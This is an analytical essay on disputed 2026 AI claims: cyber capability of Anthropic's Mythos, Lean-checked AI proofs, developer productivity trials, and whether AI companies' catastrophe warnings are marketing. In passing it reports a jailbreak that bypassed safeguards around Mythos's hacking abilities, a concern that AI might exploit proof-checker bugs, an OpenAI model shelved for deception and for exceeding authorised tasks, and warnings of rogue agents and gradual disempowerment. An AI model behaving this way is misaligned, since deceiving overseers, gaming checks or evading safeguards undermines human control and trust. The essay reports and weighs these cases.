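Sceptics then pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to be about as capable, and its release had caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 also finished AISI's network in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, traced part of this dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos. Some tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had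 completed, in three of ten.

A lead of six to three could easily be luck when each model has only ten attempts. Epoch AI had more data because it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several benchmarks first used to compare the two models were too easy to separate them, since both scored near the maximum.

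Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, so some of the increase may reflect people searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, tried Mythos after several other AI tools, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. By contrast, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

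Anthropic later published some of the missing error rates in an update, which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of the company, examined. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real. That makes about 1,590 confirmed flaws, which is a lot but not yet "thousands". The rate could be lower among the unchecked reports if the reviewers began with the most promising ones.

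Anthropic was closer to the truth about exploiting flaws than Marcus and Newport, who had seen only incremental progress. The critics had a point about discovering flaws, because earlier models were already very good at it. Khlaaf's complaint holds up best because it concerned the evidence Anthropic had published by April, which no later test could change. It is still unclear whether the model was too dangerous to release, because nobody has reported testing it against a network that people were defending.

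Outsiders had similar trouble with the next models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the models' technical documentation overstated how far anyone could verify it. The analysis found similar limitations in documents from OpenAI and Google.

### Erdős, Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it"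 (Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025).

The exaggeration came from a small change of wording. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had written that the problems were "listed as open", which was true. Weil called them "previously unsolved" and added that they had all been open for decades. His evidence was the status of ten entries on a website, so the claim was hype even if he believed it. He later deleted the post.

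GPT-5 had been useful, since a specialist had missed those papers. But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, drew the much broader lesson that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". One executive's mistake about ten problems was poor evidence of what the next model could do.

Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. At first this looked like the Erdős episode again. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, noted that OpenAI announced the result on a call with reporters before anyone outside the company could read the proof. It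 was reasonable for sceptics to suspend judgement that day. A month later Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, listed the result among theorems with formal proofs.

Hales explains that a formal proof derives every step from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, so confidence in the proof no longer depends on trusting the author.

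The claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can still mislead people. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about such a claim: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be surprisingly hard. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least three. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that false statement, but a different slip might leave one that is true but much easier to prove than the real theorem, and a computer would accept its proof.

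These questions matter for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Fewer than half of the 722 papers had Lean code, and none of those three did. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the full conjecture, though a hurried reader might have assumed it did. In mid-November people had still not checked many of the papers in this way, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

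Even so, experts wary of the rush to formalise mathematics were impressed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising it badly would cause lasting damage, but also wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

The hardest test came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge was more careful than Weil had been. He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He also released the whole proof at once, as 17 million lines of Lean code.

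*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its main library answered Buzzard's four questions within a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in the library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's version of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

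AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. In *Riemann con leche*, the programmer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

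Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day, in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

Machine checking removed the doubt that had discredited most earlier claims, though sceptics could still reasonably question other things. Comparing the Erdős post with the Riemann proof makes the change clearer.

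| Possible doubt | Erdős problems, October 2025 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics correct? | Yes, in the papers GPT-5 found | Yes, several independent checkers accept the proof |
| Is it new? | No | Yes, nobody had proved it since 1859 |
| Did AI do it alone? | GPT-5 did the searching and people had done the mathematics | No, an expert guided Claude for months |
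| Does anyone understand it? | Yes, the papers explain it | Not yet |

Nobody understands the proof yet because there is no readable version to study. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a written version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and it may take them years to extract the ideas from this one. Critics have a good argument that this leaves the most valuable part of the work undone, but they can no longer credibly claim that the AI only produced something that looks like a proof.

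The amount of human help also varies. Alpöge worked with Claude repeatedly over months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So although the Riemann proof is the greater achievement, the October papers are in one respect better evidence of what AI can do by itself.

Credit for the Navier–Stokes result has been in dispute since the day OpenAI announced it, and Lean can't settle that question. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related mathematics, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They say this work may have influenced OpenAI's model without acknowledgement, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any connection.

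The dispute matters for capability as well as reputation, because if the model picked up the central idea from Buckmaster and Alpöge, it did less of the mathematics than OpenAI says, though still far more than GPT-5 did when it looked up old papers. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI holds the records of what its model saw. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge have since produced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. This shows that they could reach such a result with AI help, but not how OpenAI reached its own.

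Voss reports that three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding. Over the next ten weeks, the companies addressed the concern about verification fairly well, at least for the most famous theorems. They have made less progress on the other two.

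### Programmers who felt faster

Many programmers say AI speeds up their work, and for a long time their own impressions were the main evidence. In 2025 METR tested the claim in a randomised trial, using the AI tools available between February and June. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long it took.

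The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80.

The trial showed that people can be badly wrong about their own speed, and that finding still holds. The 19% figure comes from early-2025 tools that nobody would now choose, so it doesn't describe the AI of late 2026. The people using those tools also knew their code very well already, so they had unusually little to gain from help.

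METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to trust them much. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people soon repeated the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost.

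The trial ran into trouble because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

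A hypothetical example shows how much of the time saved by AI this could hide. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to two hours each. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of nearly half. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their expectations had some predictive value even if the real gains were modest. The analysis covered only the tasks developers submitted, and the largest gains would be on the ones they withheld. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was helping developers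 more in early 2026 than a year before, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

Other evidence from 2026 avoids this problem but has different weaknesses. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI made them about three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They estimated that in March 2025 the increase in value was already a factor of 1.3. METR's first trial was running that month, and its developers were slower with AI but felt faster. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimates could still be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

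Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done. Others at METR disagree with his estimate, which assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes longer or worse code than people did, the true gain is smaller.

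Epoch AI tried to allow for this by judging the work rather than counting lines of code. It examined public contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The measure depends on AI models' estimates of human effort, and engineers who build a coding agent probably use it better than most people.

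The sceptics were therefore right about the developers METR tested in early 2025, and those who felt faster were wrong. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up many programmers, in some companies by a lot. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is further evidence of this, though it measures the company's progress and not how fast individual staff work. How much AI speeds up an ordinary programmer remains uncertain.

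### Why some disputes ended sooner

The disputes took very different amounts of time to resolve. Bloom corrected the Erdős claim within days, and the Lean and Mathlib communities needed one day for a 17-million-line proof. Epoch AI took about nine weeks to sort out how good Mythos was at exploiting flaws. The question of how much AI speeds up programmers is nearly two years old and still has no precise answer. People argued about all of these claims at length, but those that outsiders could easily check were resolved faster. A proof is either valid or not, and anyone can download it. Measuring how much AI speeds somebody up requires knowing how fast they would work without it, and fewer and fewer people will agree to work that way.

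Most of the early claims went beyond the published evidence. Anthropic announced thousands of flaws without giving an error rate, Weil took a website's label as mathematical fact, and developers relied on their own impressions. Alpöge, the exception, made the most ambitious claim but published everything needed to test it on the same day, so the argument over whether he was right ended almost immediately.

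Later systems often did what the early claims had said, or more, which embarrassed critics who had exposed a bad claim and then treated it as evidence about the future. Bloom wrote only that GPT-5 had not solved those ten problems, and he is still right. Olson inferred that superintelligence was getting further away, but within a year AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. However, well-known disputes like these three tend to involve systems that keep improving. Exaggerated claims about products that quietly failed are tested less often, so we can't tell from these cases how often AI companies' claims come true.

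Newport concluded from the Mythos affair that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until someone can verify it independently. This is sensible advice for a newspaper reader, and it would have prevented some needless alarm in April. It works less well for somebody who runs a hospital's computers. If Anthropic was right, waiting for confirmation left known flaws open for longer, while installing updates early is a small burden even if the company was exaggerating. While the dispute continued, AISI similarly advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access and keep good logs.

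Independent checks also depend on companies' cooperation. AISI could test Mythos because Anthropic let it, and Epoch AI had to work from what others had published. Schneier and Lie want governments to coordinate outside audits, require companies to disclose overall error rates, and fund access for academic researchers. Under such rules, Khlaaf would have had the false-positive rate she wanted in April.

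## Whether warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising

Leaders of AI companies have warned that AI could displace workers on a huge scale or even end the human race, and some critics regard these warnings as another kind of hype. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues that such criticism both depends on hype and feeds it. The paper discusses "emotion AI", software that is supposed to detect what people feel. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on the danger of mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works very well. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to focus on the harm that existing emotion AI does.

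A warning is criti-hype only if the claim behind it is inflated. In April 2026, anyone who warned that Claude Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working attacks was repeating Anthropic's claim, but later tests supported it. So a critic who calls a warning criti-hype first has to show that the machine lacks the claimed ability.

"Doom marketing" is a stronger charge because it concerns motive. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and critics say companies give warnings for this reason. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who thought that Elon Musk talked about AI risk to increase sales. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* named Sam Altman as "Exhibit A" of "AI panic marketing". Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (April 2026). Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies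 distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained to the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warnings make people think that a company's AI is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for AI that they think is powerful.
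3. The companies know this.
4. Therefore the companies give the warnings in order to raise their own value.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix give one of the fullest versions of this argument. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. In the panic about AI, they argue, the people raising the alarm run the companies that make the product. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". Protesters can unintentionally add to this effect if they treat "AI" as a single creature with a will of its own, because that confirms how the companies portray it.

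Warnings raise some people's estimate of AI, as Thomas Friedman's column about Mythos showed, but the effect depends on the kind of danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Tobacco firms had nothing to gain from admitting danger, because what made cigarettes harmful was not what smokers wanted from them. But a program that can break into a bank's computers can also find the security holes that the bank needs to repair, so a warning about hacking also advertises the program's usefulness, unlike a warning that it deceives its users.

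The evidence that a frightening reputation raises a company's valuation is weaker. Podcast Digest's *CNBC Squawk on the Street with Pauline Yang* (2026) summarises an interview with the investor who led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. In February, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, when its revenue was running at about $9 billion a year. In late May, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, they valued it at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Relative to annual revenue, the valuation fell from about 42 times to about 21 times. Another investor, quoted in Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise?* (2026), also pointed to growth "well ahead of our expectations".

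If investors had been paying a large premium for the danger, the multiple would probably have risen. These figures don't rule out a smaller premium, since multiples usually fall as a company grows, and both investors had reason to defend the price they paid. The warnings may also have added to the revenue, if businesses that read about Mythos then bought other Claude models. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure either effect.

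Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" right after the company unveiled Mythos, and that Altman called this "fear-based marketing". So at least one chief executive thinks that fear can help sell AI, or that accusing a rival of using fear can. But the companies also know that fear can turn voters and lawmakers against them. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described them as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI, and said their worst case was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election.

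Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion about motive would not follow. A heating engineer who warns that a boiler might explode will earn money by replacing it. That is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the engineer is dishonest or that the boiler is safe, because an honest engineer who had found a crack would give the same warning.

### A resignation at Anthropic

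On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

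Parts of the posts read like advertising. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Coxon's prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". His finances help show whether he was selling something, which the wording alone can't settle. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but publicly accusing the company of recklessness was a strange way to raise its value. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the race would do later. He would probably have claimed more if he had been inventing a scandal.

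Two senior colleagues who had not resigned then backed him, in statements reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods to "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

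Hubinger and Marks worked for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a sceptic could discount their agreement, but what they said is harder to explain as salesmanship. A company might advertise its product by saying it will be extremely powerful, but admitting that it doesn't know how to control the product is poor advertising, especially when its brand is safety.

Critics have better evidence in the company's decision to keep building. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed slowing the growth of AI capability, not stopping it. This raises the question of why he didn't stop if he really thought the technology might kill everyone. Marks answered that companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would take their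 place. People can sincerely believe this, and it may be true, but it is also very convenient for them because continuing makes them rich.

### Reactions from Washington

The loudest responses came from politicians, few of whom treated the warning as an advertisement. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, said the risks were frightening and AI needed guardrails. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

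The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports objections to the warning. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not neutral, since his department was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Gary Marcus, who had no such dispute, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy".

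David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Now he wrote that its share offering must wait until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. If the warnings were meant to impress investors, they also led to a call to delay the offering. A campaign can backfire, so this doesn't prove that nobody planned one. But the companies already feared a political backlash before Coxon posted anything.

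The size of Coxon's audience, 169 million views by 13 September, does not confirm the warning, though supporters sometimes cite it as if it did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. The arguments had hardly changed, but by September many Americans were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the belief is true.

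### Warnings from people with less to sell

Luccioni and LaCroix write that the main proponents of catastrophic risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies. Their claim doesn't fit the history well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio issued his own warning that May.

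The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Some of these researchers worked in industry, and people throughout a field can like to feel that their work is important, but an individual survey answer doesn't advertise anything. The figures are also close enough to Hubinger's that he can't have invented his to help sell shares.

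Not every outside supporter was independent. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that a catastrophic loss of control was possible in the very near term. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

The warnings may still be wrong, since Hinton and Bengio could be mistaken about AI and the survey measured opinion, not risk. But their agreement rebuts the narrower charge that the companies made up the fear.

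### What danger claims have cost

Warnings that harm a company's business are better evidence of sincerity than harmless ones, provided the company could foresee the harm. In the best-known example, it is unclear whether it could. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said its only option was to switch both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that this happened in the same month Anthropic filed for its share offering and could make investors doubt the company's prospects.

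According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and would work on rival models too. The government's reasons are unknown. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The models came back on 1 July, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear why officials had changed their minds.

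Some observers suspected a political motive, since Trump had in February ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the dispute over military use. Others blamed the company's publicity. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company which calls its product a munition "in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. Both explanations could be partly right.

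On Girnus's reading, the warnings made Mythos seem powerful, as the doom-marketing argument requires, but the most important audience was a government that could ban it. The order is little evidence of why Anthropic gave the warnings, because the company does not seem to have expected such a response and called it a misunderstanding. It is more informative that Anthropic kept giving warnings after losing two products for nearly three weeks. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that Amodei warned in the September essay that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months. The company was hoping to begin marketing its shares about a month later.

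OpenAI's loss had a clearer cause. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI chose to take this loss, and it also admitted to a defect that would put off most business customers. But the loss was fairly small, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

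Other behaviour fits the sceptical view better. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that strict licensing can protect established companies, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. The draft was stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with bold stands that it took at substantial cost. Even if Anthropic lobbied for rules that suited it, it could still believe its warnings.

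### Fear and reassurance about jobs

In May 2026, the two leading AI companies gave opposite forecasts about jobs within a week of each other. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". OpenAI's Sam Altman told the head of an Australian bank that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would have disappeared by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports these remarks alongside mixed evidence. Meta had just laid off nearly 8,000 people, but unemployment had risen mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI, and advertisements for software engineers had risen more than 18% in a year while job advertisements overall had fallen.

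Both messages could help to sell AI. Olah's warning may lead an employer to expect a smaller wage bill, and Altman's reassurance makes it easier to introduce AI without staff resistance. Altman has also given warnings, saying in 2023 that "we face existential risk".

The charge that warnings of doom are marketing is less useful if cheerful forecasts count as marketing too. If a frightening forecast is marketing because it makes the product sound powerful, and a cheerful one because it makes the product sound safe, then nothing a company says about jobs could count against the charge. A reader who wants to know whether office jobs will disappear has to look at the employment figures.

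### Newport's alternative

Cal Newport disagrees with the warnings but doesn't think they are mainly a sales technique. In June he mocked the companies for "doom trolling", which Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* explains as solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting helpless to prevent it. In two essays after Coxon's resignation, he argued that the fear is sincere but mistaken, and that it does harm by excusing recklessness.

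In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport says that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, not from AI in general. That system is an agent with hacking tools, a language model stripped of its safeguards, few limits on what it may do, and permission to run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop work on such agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". Since he sees no commercial reason for them to continue, he guesses that they are driven by an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

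The second essay argues that such a belief could do damage even if it is false, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the harm they cause. Newport's example is the summer's attack on Hugging Face, which he blames on OpenAI's hurry to do well on a hacking test. He allows that the company's planned share offering may have added to the pressure, but says conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that ideology matters more.

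Newport's claim about revenue is the weakest part of his argument. Customers do pay for agents that work for hours without supervision, and companies have a safety reason to test them with hacking tools, since criminals will try the same thing. That safety reason justifies the tests, but not running them behind poor barriers. Newport is also more certain that these companies can't build superintelligence than the evidence on recent progress justifies.

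His account of the motive is more persuasive, partly because Coxon, who disagrees with him about superintelligence, describes nearly the same thing. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If they are right, the staff's sincerity is not very reassuring, because people who believe that everyone's survival depends on getting there first have a reason to carry on whatever the consequences. A company that warned people only to make sales would stop once the warnings began to lose it customers.

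But the belief doesn't always lead to haste. In July, well over a thousand employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A public warning is weak evidence of a company's motives because both sincere and cynical companies have reasons to give one. To use invented figures, suppose that a sincere company would warn the public 80% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time. Someone who is 50% confident that a company is sincere should become only 57% confident after it gives a warning. Giving up a profitable release would be stronger evidence. If a sincere company would do that 30% of the time and a cynical one 5% of the time, the same person should move from 50% to 86%. It is therefore worth looking for behaviour that a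 cynical company would avoid.

Unflattering detail in a warning would be some evidence that it isn't advertising, since an advertiser would talk about hacking and scientific genius and say little about deception or failed alignment tests. Someone could also compare several years of warnings with the dates of product launches and funding rounds to see whether the warnings cluster around them. Amodei's remarks about jobs in April came just after a launch, but a single case could easily be coincidence. If the warnings faded once the shares were on sale, that would also suggest they were advertising.

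Promises that outsiders can check are more useful still. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and within hours Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company that wanted only publicity would delay giving evaluators access, or let them in and then stop them from publishing anything embarrassing.

The most direct evidence would be what company leaders say in private. If an executive wrote a memo calling the risk of extinction negligible in the same month as giving a speech warning of it, the memo would strongly support the charge of doom marketing. Courts sometimes force companies to hand over such documents. In the meantime, an outside body could test Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority by surveying staff anonymously, since they can't promote a company through anonymous answers.

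## Whether belief in superintelligence takes power away from people

Even sincere warnings and promises about AI can reduce the influence of the people who hear them, whether or not the AI ever arrives. Suppose a hospital's managers announce that AI will run the wards within five years. If the nurses stop going to staffing meetings because they see no point, they lose the feeling of influence first and their actual influence soon afterwards. If the managers cite the forecast to abolish the meetings, the nurses lose actual influence however confident they feel.

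The nurses could also lose influence because the AI works. Once the hospital can treat patients without them, threatening to strike gives them no leverage. Critics who call superintelligence a disempowering myth mostly worry that the forecast itself will cause people to lose power. Many people who expect very capable AI fear a similar loss, but they expect the machines to cause it.

### When nobody needs human work

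Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by machines. They say economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems need human work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their labour.

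If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would earn less and so matter less as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. AI companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. People might live comfortably on state payments for a long time while deciding less and less. In the worst case, they could no longer afford necessities.

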